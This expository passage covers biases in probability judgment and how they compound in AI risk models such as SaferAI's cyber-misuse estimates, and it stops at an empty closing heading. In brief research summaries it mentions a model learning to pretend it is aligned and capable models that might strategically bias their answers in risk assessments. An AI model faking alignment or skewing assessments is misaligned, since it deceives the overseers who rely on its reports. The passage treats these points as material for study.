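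Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the judged probability that A is true rather than B as

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

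where $s$ is the *support* for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Listing the parts of an event ("unpacking" it) usually raises its support, and judging the parts separately can raise the combined support further:

$$s(\text{homicide}) \leq s(\text{homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger}) \leq s(\text{by an acquaintance}) + s(\text{by a stranger})$$

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The other half had a form that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave these three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent,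 compared with 31 percent in the first group.

Another 52 doctors read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14 percent for dying in the hospital, 26 percent for dying later within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer than that. The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the averages add up to 164 percent. An analyst who added the first three would put the chance of death within ten years at 95 percent, while the estimate for living longer implies 31 percent.

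Adding up the probabilities of separately judged pathways tends to give too high a total, whereas lumping pathways together under "other" tends to give too low a total. Koehler and colleagues found that the excess grows when the evidence fits every option. They told 115 people about a course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, the only possibilities. For all but seven people, the four probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. The excess was larger for a course that suited all four majors, such as statistics, than for one that suited none, such as French literature. News that an AI model has become much better at programming might have a similar effect, since it seems to make every route to a cyberattack more likely.

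For a step in a chain, the alternative is that the step doesn't happen. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the heart patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay and another group for his chance of dying, the average answers added up to 99 percent. Unpacking can still move such an estimate in either direction. If success and failure have equal support, the step gets a probability of 0.50. If a list of ways to fail then raises the support for failure by a third, the estimate drops to 0.43. Doing this at five steps cuts the probability of the whole chain by more than half, from 0.031 to 0.014. A list of ways to succeed would raise it instead. Assessors can limit this bias by describing success and failure in equal detail.

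The size of the effect varies. In the 1978 fault-tree study, adding detail to branches changed people's estimates only slightly, but presenting one branch as two made it seem more important.

### The pull toward equal shares

The number of categories affects people's estimates even when the category names don't bring new possibilities to mind. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by assigning equal probability to every listed category, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found this bias toward equal probabilities for both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

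This helps explain the results with the pruned trees. In the full tree, equal shares would give each of the seven categories 14 percent, so "other" and the three branches missing from the pruned tree would total 57 percent. In the pruned tree, "other" is one of four categories, so its equal share is only 25 percent.

Wording alone can change the number of categories people consider. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a study by Fox and Rottenstreich, compares two questions about the same event, Sunday being the hottest day of next week. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, hotter or not, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

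Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such estimates as a mixture of what the assessor believes and an equal division among the categories. A simple version is

$$\hat{p} = (1 - w)\,p + \frac{w}{K}$$

where $p$ is the assessor's underlying belief, $K$ is the number of categories and $w$ is the strength of the pull. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, derives a similar pull from a person who wants to report something close to a hidden belief but also prefers a more even distribution.

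Even a weak pull, with $w = 0.1$, matters in a chain. A step either happens or doesn't, so $K$ is 2 and the pull is toward 0.50. If six steps each have a probability of 0.90, the pull lowers each estimate to 0.86 and the probability of the whole chain from 0.53 to 0.40. If three barriers each fail with probability 0.10, the pull raises each estimate to 0.14 and the probability that all three fail from 0.0010 to 0.0027. The pull therefore leads to underestimates for chains of likely steps and overestimates for chains of unlikely ones.

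When the categories cover every possible outcome, their probabilities still add up to 1, but some probability moves from likely categories to unlikely ones. If an assessor believes that a deployment has a 96 percent chance of going well and a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster, the formula turns the 4 percent into 8.6 percent when the form lists just those two outcomes. If the form instead splits disaster into four kinds, their total becomes 11.6 percent, although the assessor has no new evidence. Asking for a lower and an upper probability doesn't remove the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that these ranges also depend on how the outcomes are divided.

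### Narrow ranges, most likely values and extreme probabilities

People also give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues summarize experiments in which people gave ranges meant to have a 98 percent chance of containing the true value. Between 20 and 50 percent of the true values fell outside, instead of 2 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution centered on the right value, the true spread was between 1.8 and 3.4 times what their ranges implied. Experts can do just as badly. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the actual height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

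The 1975 Reactor Safety Study set its confidence bounds the same way those experiments did. In 1978, official reviewers concluded, "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much.

A range that is too narrow can bias the total even if its center is right. This happens when the quantity has a long upper tail, because the size of the tail affects the mean. For a lognormal quantity whose 95th percentile is 100 times its 5th, the mean is 2.7 times the median. An assessor who gets the median right but makes the 95th percentile only 10 times the 5th gets a mean of 1.3 times the median, which is too low by a factor of about 2. If an analyst multiplies three independent inputs with this error, the mean of the product is too low by a factor of about 9. If the three inputs are losses from separate pathways and the analyst adds them, the mean of the sum is too low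 by a factor of about 2.

Entering the most likely value instead of the mean causes a similar error. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, present a method developed at the research organization SaferAI, mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For quantities such as financial damage, they then fit a PERT distribution, which has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$, a maximum $b$ and a mean of

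$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the damage from an attack is most likely to be 5 million dollars but could be anywhere from 1 million to 100 million, the mean is about 20 million. An analyst who enters only the best guess understates the expected damage by a factor of 4. The formula corrects only part of this error if the range is too narrow. With a maximum of 40 million, for example, the mean falls to about 10 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their ranges cover uncertainty about the average, not the full variation between incidents. They think this probably understates the total when a few incidents cause most of the damage, and they recommend modeling such extreme losses separately.

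When a step is almost certain, the long tail runs toward lower probabilities, so the best guess is too high. For example, a step that is most likely at 0.95 but could be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.99 has a PERT mean of 0.90. Entering best guesses therefore tends to overstate the probability of a chain of likely steps and understate that of a chain of unlikely ones, the opposite of the pull toward equal shares. It also understates the total probability of a set of unlikely alternatives.

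People's estimates of frequencies also tend to avoid the extremes. Slovic and colleagues report a study of 41 causes of death in the United States, in which people overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They put botulism at 183 deaths a year when the actual figure was 2, and heart disease at about 24,000 when it was 738,000. News coverage probably contributed. The two newspapers the researchers examined carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease kills almost 100 times as many people.

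When any of several pathways could lead to an outcome, assessors who are reluctant to give very low probabilities can greatly overestimate the total. Twenty independent pathways at 0.001 each have a total probability of about 2 percent, but an assessor who won't go below 0.01 gets 18 percent. Reluctance to give very high probabilities makes a chain of near-certain steps look much too doubtful. Six steps at 0.99 each give 0.94, but an assessor who won't go above 0.95 gets 0.74. The same reluctance about the claims in a safety case makes the system look less safe than it is.

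Other experiments found the opposite problem. When people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right, only 73 percent of the answers they gave at 100 to 1 were correct. At odds of a million to one or more, 90 percent were correct. These results are consistent with the study of death counts, because people can be too timid when they estimate how often something happens and too sure when they judge whether their answer is right. Moving every estimate toward 0.50, or every estimate away from it, would correct one error but make the other worse. Records of an assessor's past estimates are a better guide to which correction is needed.

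### Missing pathways and unnecessary steps

A total can also be biased because the tree is missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* lists several ways experts have overlooked routes to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. The operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, partly because of poor training and control room design. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose.

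Leaving out a pathway to harm always lowers the total of an OR gate. The standard allowance for this is a *leak* term, a probability $p_0$ that the event happens through some route that isn't in the model. With $n$ independent listed pathways, the total becomes

$$P = 1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

Three pathways at 0.02 each give a total of 0.059 without a leak and 0.087 with a leak of 0.03. The leak $p_0$ is hard to choose because it is the same kind of judgment as "all other problems" on the car diagram, where the mechanics gave about half the correct figure and the students about a third. A count of past events, if there is one, is a better basis because it includes failures by routes that nobody has listed. At the time Slovic and colleagues wrote, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. Engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability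 for a new dam, but one whose fault tree gave 1 in 10,000 would have had good reason to look for missing branches.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. Their example lists of attackers, targets and methods have 560 combinations, and they model only a small number, chosen as the most relevant based on history and expert opinion. They concede that this favors familiar kinds of attack, though they think new kinds will probably be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Both choices make the figures too low as estimates of total AI-enabled cyber risk, but Murray and colleagues do not present them as such.

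Including unnecessary steps also lowers the total. Disabling a company's backups before demanding a ransom may help attackers, but they can sometimes succeed without doing so. If they disable the backups 40 percent of the time, and the attack is 80 percent as likely to succeed when they don't, the correct factor for this step is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$. An assessor who treats the step as necessary enters 0.40 and makes the total too low by a factor of 2.2. Two such steps would make it too low by a factor of almost 5. A leak term on an AND gate can allow for success without a listed step, but Murray and colleagues set that to zero as well. Instead, they leave out steps that are merely "nice to haves". They also avoid steps that could fail only for reasons an earlier step covers, because counting the same obstacle twice would lower the total twice. Unnecessary steps are part of the dispute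 over the "multiple-stage fallacy", the charge that people can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

In a safety case, the effect on the apparent risk is reversed. Multiplying in an unnecessary claim lowers confidence in the system's safety, while leaving out a necessary one raises it.

### Whether breaking a problem down helps

Estimating the parts of a quantity and combining them can be more accurate than estimating it directly, even though a breakdown can go wrong in many ways. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group estimated unfamiliar quantities directly, and the other estimated the parts, which the researchers then combined. The second group was more accurate, especially on problems that people knew little about.

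Later work narrowed that conclusion. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalyzed earlier studies and found that multiplying component estimates improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and highly uncertain answers, but not on six others. In new experiments, this method often made estimates worse when the answer was not extreme and uncertain. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (MacGregor, 2001), a review, therefore recommends the method mainly for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated component errors.

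These experiments mostly used quantities that researchers could look up, so they are indirect evidence about the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. But they suggest that decomposition helps more when reasonable people's direct estimates range from one in a million to one in ten than when they range from 0.4 to 0.6.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, analyzed the random error in a probability that an assessor builds up from separate scenarios:

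$$P(A) = P(A \mid B_1)P(B_1) + P(A \mid B_2)P(B_2) + \cdots$$

When an assessor splits a question into scenarios, the overall estimate is a weighted average of the conditional estimates, so independent errors partly cancel. If two scenarios are known to be equally likely and each conditional estimate has a typical error of 10 points, the result has a typical error of about 7 points. But if the conditional questions are harder and the typical error is 15 points, the result has a typical error of about 11, which is worse than a direct estimate with a typical error of 10. Averaging also does not reduce a bias that the estimates share. In a chain, the assessor multiplies the estimates and so loses the benefit of averaging.

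Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off in how finely to divide a risk. Smaller steps are easier to think about, easier to match with a particular AI benchmark, and more useful for finding where a safeguard would help most. But a finer model has to specify particular pathways, and it will miss some that an expert would have allowed for when judging the step as a whole. Different experts may imagine different mechanisms for the same small step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen. Dividing a risk more finely also adds work, and a single risk model can already take experts up to a month part-time.

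One rule is to keep dividing a risk scenario into steps until an expert can estimate each step and the model includes the different ways AI could affect it, but to stop where choosing sub-steps would add more error than it removes. This is usually the case when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how. For example, if an insurer knows how often ransomware groups get into a certain kind of network, that figure already includes break-ins by methods nobody would have thought to list.

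Expert review can catch some bad estimates. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the written reasons for them, and sent the model to one of their expert reviewers. The reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and a few planted errors are easier to notice than a bias of a few points shared by all twelve estimates.

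Murray and colleagues also use a language model as an estimator, prompting it to play five cybersecurity experts and averaging the answers. To check its consistency, they used two different benchmarks to elicit estimates about the same kind of AI capability. The estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, but both could still be biased in the same direction. Other tests checked whether the estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, changed sensibly with stronger attackers or defenders, and resembled those of human experts. None of these tests compared the model's direct estimate for a whole chain with the product of its estimates for the steps, which would reveal Bar-Hillel's bias.

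## Dependent events and shared errors

When a language model gives similar answers to two related questions, the same error may have affected both. This can happen even if the events are unrelated, and events can depend on each other even when every estimate is accurate.

Suppose a company has two backup generators. If both are in a basement that might flood, their failures are dependent. If they are in different cities but an engineer took both failure rates from the same outdated manual, the failures may be independent, but both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. These problems need different fixes, since moving one generator upstairs would make the failures less dependent but correcting the estimates would require a better manual.

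### Failures with a common cause

A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause disables several components. PTC's *Product Rule*, a manual page from an engineering software company, gives the example of two equally strong items that suffer the same shock in transport. A load heavy enough to break one will probably break the other, so multiplying their failure probabilities does not give the probability that both fail.

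The simplest correction is the *beta-factor model*, which divides each part's failure probability $Q$ in two. A fraction $\beta$ comes from causes that disable both parts at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one of them. The probability that both parts fail is then approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)\,Q\right]^2$$

If two parts each fail with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high. Once one part has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11 percent instead of 1 percent.

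Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from the common cause, so more redundancy barely helps. Adding a third identical part that the common cause also disables lowers the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the parts failed independently, the probability with three parts would be 0.000001.

A common cause also changes how bias compounds. An assessor who puts $Q$ a sixth too low makes the joint probability 31 percent too low if the parts are independent, but only 18 percent too low if $\beta$ is 0.1, because the larger term contains $Q$ only once. The joint probability now depends heavily on $\beta$, and entering 0.05 instead of 0.1 makes it 45 percent too low. Nuclear engineers can estimate $\beta$ from decades of pump and valve failures, but AI safeguards have no record that long.

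The model is crude because a real common cause may disable only two of three parts. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) reviews studies of the error from ignoring dependence. In one of them, Klein and Moeschberger (1987) found that the size of the error depends on the correlation between two components' lifetimes and on their relative average lifetimes.

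### AI safety techniques that fail together

Several AI companies rely on *defense in depth*, which means using multiple protections so that the system stays safe if some fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, the same as for a single technique.

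To see which techniques might fail together, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could defeat a technique. Three are cheap to add to current training methods: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. By their assessment, all three share five weaknesses:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
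- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Further training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

Six of the seven techniques have the last weakness. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives developers a reason not to use it. They see more promise in combining two techniques with mostly different weaknesses: debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty.

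Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgments rather than measurements. Some are unsettled even within the paper. For example, the table marks iterated amplification, a method in which a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. A shared weakness also isn't enough to determine how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated, because that depends on how often the condition occurs and how reliably it makes each technique fail.

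Suppose three techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and a condition that defeats all three occurs with probability 0.03. The probability that all three fail is then about 0.030, compared with 0.001 if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth technique of the same kind would barely change the 0.030. Adding a less reliable technique that fails 30 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.009. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways.

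### When correlation raises the total and when it lowers it

Correlated failures make redundant safeguards less reliable, but they can make a process more reliable when every stage has to work. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a system in which a language model classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. Each stage produces a set of possible labels and fails if the correct label is missing. Across six models and two datasets, the average correlation $\rho$ between the two stages' failures was 0.298.

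If the stages fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Li calculates the effect of correlation for two stages that each fail 5 percent of the time. If the stages fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is 0.0975, and the probability that both fail is 0.0025. With the measured correlation, the probability that at least one fails is 15 percent lower, at 0.0833, while the probability that both fail is 6.7 times as high, at 0.0167. The average number of failures per case is the same, but more of them occur in the same cases. The figure for joint failure illustrates what would happen if the stages were redundant checks, a setup Li did not test.

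The same reasoning applies to an attacker's successes. Suppose half of all attacking groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps with probability 0.9, while the rest are unskilled and succeed with probability 0.3. The overall probability of success at each step is then 0.6. If an attack needs both steps, multiplying gives 0.36, but the true probability is 0.45. If either step is enough, assuming independence gives 0.84, but the true probability is 0.75. Ignoring this kind of dependence therefore understates the risk when an attack needs every step and overstates it when any one step is enough.

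Conditional probabilities solve the problem for the chain if assessors condition on what has already happened. A group that succeeded at one step is probably skilled, so the right figure for the next step is 0.75, and the probability that both steps succeed is $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$.

Using a different AI model for each stage may not remove the correlation. It persisted when Li paired different models, which suggests that some traffic is hard for every model. The correlation also varied greatly between datasets, from about zero on one to about 0.58 on the other. In an earlier design, the second stage's attack labels only renamed the first stage's traffic categories, which produced a very high correlation that was not evidence about the models. Two steps in a risk model can likewise be correlated because they describe the same obstacle in different words.

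With three or more events, even exact probabilities for every event and every pair don't determine the chance that at least one occurs. In Li's example, three failures each have a probability of 0.50, and each pair occurs together with probability 0.27, a correlation of 0.08. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 0.875. Li constructs two cases that fit the individual and pairwise probabilities. In the first, the chance of at least one failure is 0.73 and the chance that all three occur is 0.04. In the second, those chances are 0.96 and 0.27.

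The rule that positive dependence makes "any fail" less likely and "all fail" more likely therefore needs a condition called *association*, which is stronger than positive correlation between pairs. Failures are associated when every two quantities that never decrease as failures are added have a covariance of zero or more.

### One uncertain rate used twice

Suppose that two valves of the same type fail independently, but nobody knows the failure probability that both valves share. It is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, so its mean is 0.10, and an analyst who multiplies the means puts the chance that both valves fail at 0.01. But if the probability is 0.01, both fail with probability 0.0001, and if it is 0.19, both fail with probability 0.0361. The average of these is 0.0181, nearly twice the analyst's figure.

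Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to this effect in 1981, and nuclear engineers now call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. If $X$ is the uncertain failure probability that both valves share, the chance that both fail is the mean of $X^2$, and

$$E[X^2] = (E[X])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

A variance is never negative, so the mean of the square is at least as large as the square of the mean. The difference disappears if the uncertainties about the two valves are unrelated.

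Reliability engineers often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution. If $\ln X$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $E[X] = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$ and $E[X^2] = e^{2\mu + 2\sigma^2}$. Dividing the second expression by the square of the first gives

$$\frac{E[X^2]}{(E[X])^2} = e^{\sigma^2}$$

Engineers usually state the width of the distribution as an *error factor*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. An error factor of 3 means that the rate has only a 5 percent chance of being more than three times its median. Since the error factor equals $e^{1.645\sigma}$, it determines the correction:

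| Error factor | $\sigma$ | Correction for two parts | Correction for three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 7.1 | 357 |

Each pair of parts contributes one factor of $e^{\sigma^2}$. Three parts form three pairs, and $n$ parts form $n(n-1)/2$, so the correction grows very quickly as parts are added.

The largest corrections apply only to rare events. A probability can't exceed 1, so the mean of its square can't exceed its mean, and the correction factor for two parts is at most 1 divided by that mean. This limit is 10 for a mean of 0.10, but only 1.25 for a mean of 0.80. Suppose one uncertain probability, with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, applies to all six steps of a chain. If it has a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, the mean probability of the whole chain is 0.32, compared with 0.26 from multiplying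 the six means. The difference is noticeable but much less than an order of magnitude.

An analyst may need to correct for a common cause and for shared knowledge at the same time. If the two parts have a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a mean failure probability of 0.01 with an error factor of 10, correcting for shared knowledge raises the probability that both fail from 0.0011 to 0.0016. The increase is less than 50%, rather than sevenfold, because the common-cause term contains the uncertain rate only once.

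When an analyst adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, shared uncertainty widens the range of the total but leaves its mean unchanged. Correcting for shared uncertainty does not remove a bias, such as one from an outdated manual.

### How nuclear and NASA analysts handle it

NASA analysts put similar items into a *correlation class*, and every item in the class receives the same sampled value in each run of a Monte Carlo simulation. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, give the example of an AND gate with two events in one class, each with a mean probability of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. Multiplying the means gives 0.01, while both the formula and 20,000 simulation runs give 0.026. Simulation alone does not correct the error, because the mean returns to 0.01 if the software samples the two events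 separately.

In nuclear practice, the treatment of the state-of-knowledge correlation (SOKC) depends on how thorough the assessment is meant to be. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that the US industry standard has three grades. For the middle grade, analysts must account for the correlation when it is significant, and for the highest, they must always include it when they simulate the uncertainty. NRC guidance adds that analysts at every grade must check whether the correlation matters in any significant accident sequence or cut set. The standard counts sequences and cut sets as significant if together they make up 95 percent of the core damage frequency for a type of hazard, or if they individually contribute more than 1 percent.

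Under guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, analysts may use the uncorrected total if none of the cut sets that dominate it contains two events whose rates come from the same data. An uncorrected model can also lose some cut sets, because software saves time by discarding those below a cutoff frequency. It may discard a cut set that the correction would have made seven times more frequent.

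Choi gives two reasons why the correction hardly changes the total in many nuclear assessments. Many different accident sequences contribute to core damage, so those with correlated inputs make up a limited share. Plants also collect their own failure data, so fewer components depend on the same generic estimate. AI risk models usually lack both protections. A total may come from a single attack pathway, and the same few experts may have supplied every input.

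### The 2025 cyber-misuse models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

$$\text{number of attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

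Murray and colleagues divided the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods that lists 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. They used incident data and expert review to set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

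This structure captures some of the dependence between steps. A more capable AI raises the probabilities of many steps at once, and the benchmark level represents that common cause. Experts also estimated the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. Conditioning on only the previous step is enough if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones. However, Murray and colleagues allow the listed order to differ from the order of the real attack, and in that case the estimates can miss some dependence.

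Murray and colleagues note in their companion paper on the general method that the models also contain no link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose each attacker tries once and two situations are equally likely, one with 100 attackers who each succeed with probability 0.1 and another with 300 who each succeed with probability 0.3. The average is 50 successful attacks, but multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average probability (0.2) gives only 40.

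### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a *Delphi study*, in which people make estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The nine who accepted worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give a best guess and a range for ten factors at five levels of AI capability, or 50 questions in all. Skilled forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

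The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in the question became more capable. Experts who were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

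To combine the experts' answers, the simulation picks one expert at random in each run and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This preserves each expert's tendency to give high or low estimates throughout. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves three factors unchanged, and another thinks it triples each of them. Drawing all three factors from the same expert gives a total uplift of either 1 or 27, with a mean of 14. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would be 2 for each factor and 8 for the product, and most runs would combine the two experts' views in a way that neither holds.

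One-expert sampling does not deal with errors that all the experts share. It also leaves out some of the uncertainty within each expert's views. An expert who is unsure how much a Cybench score reveals about real attacks is likely to err in the same direction on many of the factors, but the simulation draws the factors separately once it has fixed the expert and the AI's capability.

The Delphi study took too much time to repeat for all nine scenarios, so Murray and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate all five experts for the remaining scenarios. The model gave its estimates in a single round because a second round did not improve them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

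The five simulated experts agreed more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues note that this could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. The difference determines how much averaging helps. If five estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 55 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 8 percent.

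### Where the tenfold difference came from

On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. When Murray and colleagues ran both sets through the full risk model, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. They do not report how much each cause contributed to this difference, but the arithmetic limits how much each could have.

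The small gaps in the probabilities can't explain the difference in the total. If seven of the ten factors are probabilities and the language model's estimate of each was 6 percent lower than the humans', the total would differ by a factor of about 1.5. Even if all seven estimates were 15 percent lower, the factor would be only 3.1.

The gaps in the quantities alone could explain it. Lowering one estimate by 70 percent reduces the total by a factor of 3.3, so lowering two by that much reduces it by a factor of 11. Lowering three estimates by 54 percent each would reduce it by a factor of 10.

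The shape of the distributions also affects the mean total risk. The human experts' estimates produced a distribution of total risk with such a long upper tail that its mean was above the 75th percentile. The language model's distribution was much less skewed. Suppose the human and simulated experts' estimates both have a minimum of 50 attackers and a best guess of 100, but the maximum is 1,000 for the humans and 200 for the simulated experts. With the PERT formula that Murray and colleagues use for quantities, the means are 242 and 108. Multiplying three quantities with this same difference in range would produce an elevenfold gap in the mean total, even though the best guesses are identical.

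These contributions overlap if the reported gaps compare means instead of best guesses, because a longer tail raises the mean. Sampling one expert per run probably widened the difference further. When a few human experts give high figures for several quantities, the runs that use their answers can dominate the mean, while five simulated experts who mostly agree do not have this effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from a single belief. According to the companion paper by Murray and colleagues, the language model was more doubtful than the human experts that an AI able to solve everything in Cybench would be useful in practice, since that benchmark contains only competition tasks. This belief can lower many estimates at once, so they share a bias if it is wrong, whereas the human experts are the biased ones if it is right. The comparison can't settle which group is closer to the truth,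 although Murray and colleagues accept that the language model may be systematically underestimating the total.

The language model's narrow ranges also distorted the comparison with the baseline. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models' expected damage was lower with the best AI available in October 2025 than in the baseline. One reason was that the simulated experts judged that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that the language model often replaced the baseline's long-tailed distributions with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the mean. Part of the apparent benefit to defenders therefore came from a change in how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

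The same language model supplied the AI-related estimates for all the scenarios, so comparisons between scenarios may be more reliable than the totals, but only if the model's bias is similar in each. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. When they attributed the increase in risk to the four factors, no single factor consistently dominated. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the estimator is built on the same kind of architecture as the systems it assesses. They warn that more capable models might recognize when they are contributing to a risk assessment and strategically bias their answers.

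### Ten correlations or forty-five

Despite their gaps, the cyber-misuse models treat dependence more carefully than most AI risk models do. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

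One obstacle is the number of pairwise correlations to estimate, which is 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues consider this a strong argument for keeping models small. They also warn that the correlations may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

Leaving them out can be costly, however, because their effects accumulate. Suppose a total is the product of $n$ lognormal quantities that each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on the logarithmic scale, and the logarithms of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$. An analyst who assumes independence makes the mean of the total too low by a factor of

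$$e^{\rho\sigma^2 n(n-1)/2}$$

With a $\sigma$ of 0.3 (an error factor of only 1.6) and a correlation of 0.5, the mean is too low by a factor of 1.6 for five quantities and 7.6 for ten. An analyst who can't estimate 45 separate correlations can use one common value for all of them and see how the total changes as that value rises from zero.

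## Multi-stage arguments about AI catastrophe

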